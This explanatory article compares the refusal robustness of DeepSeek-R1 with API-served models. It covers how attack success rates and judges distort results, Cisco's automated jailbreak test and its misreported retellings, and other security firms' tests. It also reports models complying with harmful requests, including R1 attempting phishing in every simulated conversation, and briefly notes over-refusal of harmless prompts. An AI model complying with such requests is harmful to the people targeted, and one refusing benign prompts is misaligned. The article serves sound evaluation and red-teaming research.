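# Refusal robustness of open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 compared with API-served models

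## How refusals are produced and how they are measured

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, try to make them refuse when a user asks for help with violence, fraud or weapons. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model keeps refusing when users rephrase such a request or deliberately try to get past the refusal. Much of the recent work concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

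R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Users can read this reasoning trace. R1 is also an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights (parameters), so anyone can run or modify it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that on 24 January 2025 the model tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, under a setting that discounts style. DeepSeek also released distilled models, which are smaller models it trained on R1's outputs.

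Testers soon reported that R1 complied with nearly every harmful request, while some models available only through an API refused many. The best-known figure, Cisco's finding that R1 complied with all 50 test prompts, came from an automated attack, while other figures came from plain requests. Whether two such figures are comparable depends on where the refusals come from and how the tester counts them.

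### Two sources of refusal

A refusal can come from the model itself. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on example conversations, including some in which the reply declines a dangerous request. They also train it with rewards, which are scores that favour some replies over others. R1's training included a reward for replies that a separate safety model rated as safe. This training makes the model tend to refuse, more strongly for some requests than for others. The tendency is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them.

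A refusal can also come from a filter, a separate program or model that checks requests or replies and can block them. DeepSeek runs one on its official services and calls it a risk control system. The user may see much the same apology whether the model or the filter produced it, and often cannot tell which one did.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call these layers model-level and system-level defences, and describe filtering as the most widely used defence in production. They recommend combining the two levels, because a model whose trained refusals have failed may help the user get text past the filter. Their experiments covered 33 models and concentrated on model-level defences. Attack success varied little with size within a model family but a great deal between families, so they conclude that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

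A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. Mazeika and colleagues count it among model-level defences, but it is not in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

### Ways of reaching a model

Users can access an open-weight model such as R1 in three ways, and the layers that can produce a refusal differ among them, whereas a closed model can be accessed in only one way.

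| Route | Refusals in the weights | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or API (its interface for programs) | As trained | The developer's own |
| Another company's servers | As trained, unless the host has altered the weights | Whatever the host adds, possibly nothing |
| One's own machine | As trained, unless someone has altered the weights | None, unless the user installs one |
| A closed model, through its developer or a licensed host | As trained | The provider's, which outsiders cannot switch off |

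A user who downloads R1 gets a bare model by default, meaning one that runs without any filter. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies that whoever runs an open-weight model has to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle. They add that fine-tuning (further training), merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance. Many people run compressed copies because a full-size model like R1 is too large for most private computers, and a test result for a compressed copy does not quite apply to the model that DeepSeek published.

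Outsiders can test a closed model only as a whole service. The safety supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1's results with and without its risk control system, but gives only one figure for each of the other companies' models, which combines the model's trained behaviour with any external filter. When a filter blocked a request in the HarmBench runs, DeepSeek counted the block as a safe reply. This is fair for scoring a service, but it makes the results a poor comparison of training, because bare R1 relies on its training alone, while o1 through OpenAI's API may also include a filter.

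A downloaded model file stays the same, but a provider can change a closed model or its filters at any time without telling anyone, so a test of a closed model measures the service as it was on the day of the test.

### Direct requests, simple rewordings and jailbreaks

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. A user who asks who the murderer is has made a direct request, which openly states what the user wants. Asking the same question in Finnish, rudely, or in the style of a school essay is a simple rewording. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model name the murderer despite its training, often with the help of a program that generates and scores many candidate prompts.

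There is no sharp line between rewording a request and jailbreaking a model. A Finn who writes in Finnish is rewording, while a tester who picks a language because the model's safety training covers it badly is closer to designing an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts translation into languages such as Zulu and Guarani as a jailbreak method, but other testers might well classify it as language coverage, so readers have to check what the tester did instead of relying on the label.

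Measurements of refusal also need to distinguish between the two texts a reasoning model produces, its reasoning trace and its final answer. The model may list the steps for doing the harmful thing in the trace, then decline in the answer. A user who can see the trace still gets the steps. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both texts, so the company had evidently considered the problem, but its own figures suggest that training did not solve it. On HarmBench, with what appear to be direct requests and no filter, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a safety score of 58.0% for the answer alone and 35.0% for the answer and trace together. On the five other public benchmarks in the same comparison, including the trace changed the score by little more than one point, sometimes upwards, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions.

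### Unsafe rate and attack success rate

The unsafe rate is the share of replies that a judge marks as harmful, so a safety score of 58.0% corresponds to an unsafe rate of 42.0%. A model can engage with a request and still answer safely, for instance with a warning and general information, so a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean a high unsafe rate. On DeepSeek's in-house set of 1,120 direct requests, o1 rejected 50.4% and gave unsafe replies to 9.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6% and gave unsafe replies to 10.7%.

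The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt obtained a harmful reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it counts goals, not attacks. A tester who allows more attempts at each goal makes success easier. Papers use the term loosely. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, define the rate as the percentage of test prompts that work, with one reply to each.

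The arithmetic that links the two rates is short. Let each attempt at a request succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model gives a harmful reply with probability *p* = 0.25 on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *k* = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. A tester who sends each request once would therefore report a failure rate of about 25%, while one who sends each request ten times and counts any harmful reply as a failure would report about 94% for the same model. Even when *p* is only 1%, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 98% after 392.

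Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful reply without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 direct requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and got no harmful replies when they asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at an ordinary randomness setting, the model gave at least one harmful reply to half of the requests, by one judge's count. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies from the same model to each of 160 requests, at a very high randomness setting, and obtained an attack success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study with those requests had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge. Many of the 160 requests were mild, which inflates both percentages.

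The formula should not be used as a conversion table, though, because its assumptions rarely hold. One problem is that requests differ in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests and found that the chance of success on a single attempt varied widely across requests, with some chances too close to zero for the sample to measure. If half of the requests succeed half of the time and the rest never do, the average is 0.25, but ten attempts at each request succeed on about 50% of them, not the 94% the formula gives. Such variation always makes the actual success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula's value for the average *p*.

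The attempts are also rarely independent. An automated attack that adapts after failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. A series of similar prompts succeeds less often, because the prompts tend to fail together. If the tester has switched off randomness, the model returns the same reply each time it gets the same prompt.

### What the judge adds

No tester can read tens of thousands of replies, so most use a judge, usually another language model with written instructions. The crudest judges search for stock apologies and count any reply without one as a success. In the repetition experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, that method gave a success rate of 100%, while a language model that scored the content gave 50%. Some of the replies counted as successes by the cruder method were incoherent or off topic. The gap was wider for their translated requests, averaging 96.0% against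 2.7% across three models. Many of those supposed successes were translations of the request back into English.

A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies has little effect on an unsafe rate. But over 100 independent attempts at one request, all with harmless replies, it will wrongly flag at least one about 87% of the time, and the request will then count as a success in the attack success rate.

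A judge can also distort a comparison between models without being any less accurate on one than on the other. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both produce harmful replies half of the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates of harmful replies can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones for the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. This problem seems especially relevant to R1, whose long visible traces look quite unlike the short replies on which researchers validated most judges.

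### HarmBench

Many tests of R1 draw their requests from HarmBench, the public set that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2024. It contains 510 "behaviours", each a description of something that a model should not do. The researchers wrote them with the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide. Of these, 110 come with an image and are of no use for a text-only model like R1. The other 400 are text:

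- 200 standard behaviours, which are self-contained requests;
- 100 contextual behaviours, which attach a passage of background and ask for something specific to it;
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of protected books or song lyrics.

The set covers cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a catch-all category of general harm.

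Copyright makes up 25% of the text items and about 20% of the whole set, a large share for a harm that few people have in mind when they read that a model is unsafe. DeepSeek blames R1's weak HarmBench result on these items, saying that the model fails to refuse requests for lyrics. But they can explain only part of the result. If DeepSeek used the text items in their standard proportions, failure on every copyright item would account for 25 of the 42 percentage points of unsafe replies with the trace hidden. Other items would account for at least 17 points, or at least 40 with the trace shown.

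The original judging method treats copyright separately. A program compares hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of overlapping passages in the reply and the protected text, and counts a success only if the model reproduced the text. For everything else, the judge is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 69.9% for a search for refusal phrases. To measure willingness separately from skill, the judge counts any clear attempt at the behaviour, including computer code with errors, but not a reply that merely discusses the subject.

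Later users have changed this procedure, sometimes substantially. DeepSeek found the Llama judge unreliable and used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. It also seems to have judged the lyrics items by a looser standard than the hash comparison, since it describes marking a reply unsafe whenever the model failed to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues fixed reply length at 512 tokens (word fragments) after finding that length alone could shift attack success by up to 30% under phrase-matching judges. A reasoning model can use up 512 tokens before it reaches its answer, so a tester has to raise the limit or grade an unfinished trace.

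Evaluations also differ in the kind of request they use. The original HarmBench evaluation tested the text items with 16 methods, one direct request and 15 attacks. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, uses all 400 text items as direct requests and grades the replies with a different classifier, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. The page covers 81 models and marks this version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates leading models well. Attacks using the same 400 items may still separate them.

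## The attack tests of early 2025

On 31 January 2025 Cisco published the test behind the 100% figure. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco now owns, ran it with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Several other security companies published attack tests of R1 in the same weeks, with attack success rates from 45% to 91%.

### What Cisco did

The team drew 50 requests at random from the 400 text items in HarmBench. For each request, they ran an automatic jailbreaking program that searched for a prompt to make the model comply. The attack counted as a success if the program found one. Software flagged refusals, and people checked the apparent successes. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

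The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so the program had to succeed by changing the prompt rather than by repeating it until the model happened to comply. Cisco calls this the most conservative setting. It makes the results easier to reproduce but does not make a model more likely to refuse. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* misread Cisco's description as meaning that the models were following their safety guardrails as strictly as possible.

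Cisco left out some details that affect the result. It gave no limit on how many prompts the program could try for each request. It described R1 as a 671-billion-parameter model but did not say whether the team tested that version or a smaller distilled one, or whose servers they used. If the team used DeepSeek's own API, the company's risk control system may have been running, and the 100% attack success rate would then apply to the service rather than the model alone.

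It is also unclear how harmful the 50 successful replies were. A random sample of 50 HarmBench items should include about a dozen copyright requests, but Cisco does not mention HarmBench's check for whether the model reproduced the protected text. It says R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every prompt, which is a looser standard than a harmful answer. The human checks may have corrected for this, but Cisco does not explain what the checkers looked for.

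### Six models under the same attack

Cisco ran the program against five other models and charted the results. ITPro reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 26% for both OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reader's comment that put ChatGPT at 86% was therefore right.

The value for Claude looks like a mistake. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%, which leaves 36% for Claude. ITPro's own breakdown also supports 36%, with the attack succeeding against Claude on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of requests in the other categories. If eight of the 50 requests were about cybercrime, the attack succeeded on 7 of those and 11 of the other 42, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%.

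| Model | Weights | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 32 of 50 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |

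The last column, calculated here by the Wilson method, shows the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each result, given the small sample. Even if an attack succeeded on all 50 requests, it could still fail on up to about 25 of HarmBench's 400.

Fifty requests are enough to separate R1 from o1-preview, because their intervals are far apart, but not to separate R1 from Llama. The attack failed on two requests with Llama and none with R1. If the two models were equally easy to attack, two failures would both fall on the same model half of the time. The evidence that R1 was weaker than GPT-4o is better. The attack failed on seven requests with GPT-4o and none with R1, and if those models were equally easy to attack, all seven failures would fall on the same model only about 1.6% of the time.

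The two open-weight models have the highest rates, which fits the idea that open models are easier to attack. But Llama and GPT-4o differ by only five requests, too few to be statistically significant by the usual standard, while the closed models range from 26% to 86%, with OpenAI models at both ends. Knowing that a model was closed would have helped a user very little in predicting its result on this test. CX Today, looking at the same chart, judged that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Cisco's summary instead describes a stark contrast with other leading models that showed "at least partial resistance", though Llama resisted only two requests.

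Closed models still vary widely. In a 2026 Cisco study of 15 closed models, single-message attacks succeeded about 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded about 8% to 88% of the time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single-message attacks to 24.7% for attacks spread over a conversation, while the rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.1% to 7.9%. These figures are not comparable with those from 2025, but they show that a model's ranking depends on the attack.

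The intervals in the table do not cover that kind of uncertainty. The 26% for o1-preview comes from one program with one search limit, and a longer search might have raised it. R1's score was already at the maximum of 100%, and it would have been the same whether the program needed one prompt for each request or a hundred. The number of attempts before the first success would have been a better measure of how weak R1's refusals were.

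### How others retold the result

Cisco wrote in its summary that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". In its method section, it defines the attack success rate as the share of behaviours for which the program found a jailbreak. A reader of the summary alone could easily conclude that the researchers typed in 50 harmful requests and R1 answered them all.

Many news reports left out details of how Cisco's attack worked. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), published in Fortune, said that the team had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, and *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* (Tangermann) also described 50 jailbreaking prompts. Both descriptions omit the search, and a fixed list of 50 prompts is a much weaker test than a program that can keep looking for one that works. SecurityWeek reported that all of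 the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, but Cisco counted requests, and the program may have failed many times on a request before it succeeded.

Other accounts left out the attack almost entirely. Gizmodo mentioned attacks, but illustrated the test with an ordinary request for a script that would draw someone into a conspiracy theory. Techzine described the test as 50 random prompts, all of which the chatbot accepted. It contrasted this with the robust guardrails it attributed to chatbots from OpenAI and others, even though GPT-4o's attack success rate was 86%.

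The simplified version also appeared in the research literature. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, wrote that the Cisco team had tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench and that the model had blocked none of them, but they did not mention the attack program. Their own test put risky questions to R1 in Chinese, without such a program, and found no harmful replies. The paper therefore gives harmful-reply rates of 100% and 0% for the same model, and readers who do not know that the 100% came from an attack have no good way to reconcile them.

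In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, which is a more direct check, 42% of R1's final answers were unsafe, apparently with direct requests and no filter. That rate is high, but less than half of what the retellings imply.

### Did cheap training weaken R1's safety?

Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. It names reinforcement learning (training with rewards), chain-of-thought self-evaluation (having the model check its own written reasoning) and distillation. Its report includes no experiment that tests this. A test would train the same starting model with and without one of these methods and attack both versions. Cisco instead compared six finished models from five developers, and these models differ in their data, size and safety training, and perhaps in their filters. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the training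 methods to the result.

Cisco's own chart gives little support to the suggestion that reasoning training generally damages a model's refusals. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest attack success rate, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 96%.

Distillation is an especially odd candidate because, by Cisco's own description, DeepSeek used it to make the smaller models, so it could not have weakened the large one. The large model could conceivably have been distilled from another company's model, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs, but Cisco does not make that argument.

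Cisco's 2026 study of closed models tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, under otherwise identical conditions. With reasoning on, the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation was about 45 percentage points lower. This is one model from a different developer, so it cannot settle what happened with R1, but it is evidence against any general claim that reasoning makes models easier to attack.

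A reader who commented on the original report offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek put little effort into safety. The attack results cannot confirm that either, because they are consistent with poor safety training, good safety training that later training eroded, or a lack of filters.

Cisco has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells AI security products, including guardrails (its word for filters and similar protections), and the report advises companies to use third-party guardrails. The report also notes that the test method resembles the one in Cisco's AI Defense product. This interest does not make the measurements wrong, but the team did not report attacking R1 behind a guardrail, so the test provides no evidence about how much guardrails would help.

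### Tests by other security firms

Enkrypt AI, Qualys and AppSOC, which also sell AI security products, published their own tests in January and February 2025. All three found serious weaknesses in R1 or a model derived from it. However, their percentages measure different things, so the three tests do not replicate Cisco's.

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek-R1 is 11x more likely to generate harmful content* (2025) is a press release from the same day as Cisco's report. The company used designed attacks and reported that 45% of its harmful-content tests on R1 succeeded, 11 times the rate for o1. It did not state the number of prompts or the version of R1. Enkrypt AI's fuller *Red Teaming Report* (2025) adds that R1's rate was 6 times that of Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 times that of GPT-4o. Dividing 45% by these multiples gives about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o.

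GPT-4o looks much safer than R1 in Enkrypt's test but only somewhat safer in Cisco's. The strength of the attack could explain the difference. A strong attack pushes success rates against most models towards 100%, which leaves little room for differences between them. A weaker attack leaves more room, and dividing by a small success rate produces a large multiple. The "eleven times" figure therefore depends partly on the test, and it was also the largest multiple in Enkrypt's report. For insecure code, where 78% of attacks on R1 succeeded, Enkrypt found that R1's rate was only 1.25 times GPT-4o's, and for biased output it found R1 similar to GPT-4o and o1.

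Enkrypt's judging also raises doubts. Its press release claimed that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. The full report reprints the reply, whose title presents it as a guide to understanding and countering recruitment tactics. A reasonable judge might still object to parts of the reply, but it does not match the press release's description. Without the other replies, an outsider cannot tell how many of the successes in the 45% were like this one.

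Qualys tested a much smaller model, the distilled version of R1 with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made from one of Meta's Llama models. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reported that 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts succeeded. Its introduction refers to DeepSeek's flagship reasoning model, but the result does not describe full-size R1. It still matters because many people can run a model of the tested size at home. The 58% is a share of attempts, whereas Cisco counted a request as a successful attack if any attempt worked. If three independent attempts at a request each had a 58% chance, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time.

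Qualys also put 891 questions to the model without these jailbreaks and counted 61% as failures. The questions covered 16 categories, including factual errors, legal information and encouraging users to rely too heavily on AI. Because a wrong fact could count as a failure, the 61% is not a rate of compliance with harmful requests, and the lower failure rate with jailbreaks does not show that they made the model safer.

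AppSOC reported widely different jailbreak failure rates in two publications. Its *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* gave a rate of 91%. ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025) put the total at 6,400 tests across all categories, not only jailbreaks. Weeks later, AppSOC's *DeepSeek or Qwen for Enterprise AI?* gave a jailbreak failure rate of 37.6% for what it again called DeepSeek-R1. The failure rate for toxic language had fallen from 68% to 14.8%, while the rate for generating malware had risen slightly, from 93% to 96.7%.

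AppSOC did not explain the change. Information Security Buzz described an AppSOC test of R1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The figures it reported with Azure's filters off match the follow-up for both malware and prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in a model's input), so the lower jailbreak rate probably came from the Azure copy without filters. For the original test, AppSOC said only that it had used "a version" of R1 and warned that results could vary by version and platform. The drop of more than 50 points could be due to a different copy of the model, different prompts, or both.

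In the same weeks, the research organisation FAR.AI looked at a different weakness. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) concluded that R1's guardrails were easy to remove, as were those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune.

DeepSeek's later models remain easy to attack. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Pelrine reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to Pelrine, anyone with API access could carry out the same attacks, so a user would not need to download the model to get past its refusals.

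## Tests with direct requests and simple rewordings

In 2025 several research groups put harmful requests to R1 without using an attack program. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 0% in a Chinese-language test to 100% in a phishing simulation, but it was between 12% and 53% for five of the seven broad sets of requests. R1 was usually less safe on these requests than OpenAI's and Anthropic's API models, but about as safe as some other closed models.

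### The ASTRAL test

On 28 January 2025, about a week after R1's release, a team from Mondragon University and the University of Seville began testing a version of the model with ASTRAL, the team's own program for generating harmful requests. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 gave unsafe replies to 151 of 1,260 requests (12.0%), compared with 15 (1.2%) for a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini.

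ASTRAL combines 14 kinds of harm, such as financial crime and terrorism, with six writing styles (slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions) and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert or presenting a false fact. A language model writes three requests for each combination, for a total of 1,260. This model can look up recent news, so many of the requests, which date from November 2024, mention the US election. Role-play and false claims are also common in jailbreaks, but ASTRAL does not search for a wording that gets past a model's refusals, and both models received the same fixed list of requests.

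GPT-3.5 sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and unknown, and the researchers read all those it had not marked safe. They confirmed 148 of the 161 replies flagged as unsafe for R1, but only 13 of 20 for o3-mini, whose flagged replies were often borderline. They also judged R1's unsafe replies to be more severe and more detailed. Nobody read the replies GPT-3.5 had marked safe, so the true rates of unsafe replies could be higher for both models.

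The style of a request strongly affected how often R1 gave unsafe replies. Technical terms and role-play produced the most, followed by questions and misspellings. Slang and uncommon dialects together accounted for only 12 of the 151 unsafe replies (7.95%). Each style had 210 requests, so R1 replied unsafely to about 3% of requests in those two styles and about 17% in the other four. The choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

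This comes closest to testing simple rewording on an R1 model, but it does not isolate the effect of wording, because ASTRAL writes new requests for each style instead of rewriting one request in six styles. A request full of technical terms may ask for something more specific than one in slang, and R1 may have been responding to that difference.

The paper's "DeepSeek-R1" is the distilled version with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made from one of Meta's Llama models. The full model was too large for the researchers' computer. They ran the distilled version on their own server, so it had no provider's filter. They probably used a compressed copy, because their graphics card had 48 GB of memory and 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each.

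It is unclear whether full-size R1 would have done better or worse. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested full-size R1 and the distilled model on the same prompts. The distilled model gave more unsafe replies to a broad set of requests (54.0% against 48.4%) but fewer to requests for help with cyberattacks (77.7% against 92.6%).

The o3-mini result reflects both the model and a filter. The team had early access through OpenAI's API, which rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these rejections as safe. Of the 695 requests that got through, 15 (2.2%) received unsafe replies. If o3-mini had answered the rejected requests unsafely as often as the distilled R1 did across the whole set, its total would have been about 6.6%, still only a little over half of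 the distilled R1's rate. Outsiders cannot know how the model would have answered those requests, and the team did not know whether OpenAI would keep the filter in the public release.

The team had previously sent the same requests to older OpenAI models, when the API did not reject requests in this way. Before manual checks, GPT-3.5 flagged 161 of the distilled R1's replies as unsafe, compared with 79 of GPT-4o's and 59 of GPT-4's. R1's rate was about twice GPT-4o's, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one with o3-mini.

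### HarmBench requests

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, tested the model on 200 direct requests from HarmBench. These are probably the benchmark's 200 standard behaviours, because the study left out the copyright category. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, marked 30.0% of R1's replies as harmful, compared with 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model built on the same base.

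The table gives the share of harmful replies in each category. The numbers of requests are worked out from the published percentages.

| Category | Requests | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 46.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
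| Other illegal activities | 58 | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| General harm | 21 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Harassment | 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| All | 200 | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

R1 gave 24 more harmful replies than V3. Half of that difference came from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs, to which R1 gave 13 harmful replies and V3 gave one. This is the most worrying result in the table, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

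All four models are open-weight, so the test cannot show how R1 compares with closed models. The four differed clearly on direct requests, where Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave one harmful reply in 200. Those differences nearly disappeared when the researchers added jailbreaks that R1 had written. The harmful share rose to 73.0% for Gemma and 72.5% for R1, with the other two models at 66.0% and 76.0%.

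The HELM Safety leaderboard, whose HarmBench requests are also direct, allows a comparison with closed models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists its scores as of November 2025, on a scale where 1 is completely safe. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench, so about 53% of its replies were unsafe. GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, about the same as Gemini, while xAI's Grok-4, a closed model, scored 0.40, lower than R1. The other models came out months after R1's original release, so general progress in safety training may explain part of the gap between R1 and the best of them.

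DeepSeek blames copyright requests for R1's weak HarmBench results. Even if R1 failed all 100 of them, it must also have failed about 112 of HELM's other 300 requests, or 37%. This is close to the 30.0% in *Thoughtology*, so the copyright requests could explain most of the difference between the two tests.

On the same leaderboard, R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, HELM gives models these requests without a system prompt, so R1 did not need operator instructions to refuse them. Every model in the Institute's comparison scored at least 0.92 on this set. Someone who tried a few crude requests of this kind would have seen R1 refuse almost all of them.

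### Newer prompts and a stricter standard

Public requests like HarmBench's can end up in safety training, and a model may then refuse them more reliably than similar requests it was not trained on. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) addresses this with 120 new requests, 20 in each of six HarmBench categories. Language models wrote them from HarmBench examples, and people checked and edited them. The version of R1 tested is R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

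The judge followed the rubric of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, so a vague or useless answer gets a low score even if the model did not refuse. The researchers seem to have converted each score to a yes or no, because the published category rates are all multiples of 5%, which is what counting successes out of 20 would give.

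By this measure, 30.0% of the requests to R1-0528 succeeded. The rates were similar for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (26.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (32.5%), and higher for xAI's Grok-3-mini (50.0%). Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 5.8%, and GPT-5 ranged from 3.3% to 5.8% depending on reasoning effort. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rates in the comparison, 1.7% to 2.5%, which shows that a reasoning model with open weights can reliably refuse direct requests.

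R1's traces suggest that it noticed the problem even when it failed to refuse. In an analysis that relied partly on a language model, R1's reasoning acknowledged every time that the request was controversial. It still gave a detailed answer to 31.9% of the requests.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues used a much larger set of prompts and a stricter standard. They gave R1 and four other models the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, which cover 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. All five models did poorly. R1 gave unsafe replies to 48.4% of the prompts, V3 to 61.2%, Llama 3.3 70B to 47.1% and o3-mini to 29.9%. R1's rate was close to that of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model without reasoning training.

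The gap with o3-mini was much wider in three cybersecurity tests:

- **Help with cyberattacks.** R1 gave unsafe replies to 92.6% of 377 requests based on a catalogue of known attack techniques, compared with 85.4% for V3 and 19.1% for o3-mini.
- **Misuse of a code interpreter.** In 500 tasks where the model could write or run code, R1's unsafe rate was 50.4%, V3's was 17.8% and o3-mini's was 4.6%.
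- **Phishing.** The researchers asked each model to deceive a simulated victim, played by another language model, in 200 conversations. R1 attempted it every time, as did V3, while o3-mini did so in 5% of conversations.

R1 reached 100% on the phishing test without a jailbreak, but this was a single narrow task, and Llama 3.3 reached 96% on it. These tests also resemble carrying out a harmful job more than answering a harmful question.

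A model can lower its unsafe rate by refusing more prompts of every kind, so the same researchers also tested 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious. o3-mini refused 7.2% of them, while R1 refused 3.2% outright and another 0.8% in part. This difference is small compared with the gap in unsafe replies.

Some of the researchers work at Cisco, and a Cisco award partly funded the study. But the study found R1 slightly safer than V3 on the broadest set, which seems unlikely to result from a bias against R1.

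### Chinese-language questions

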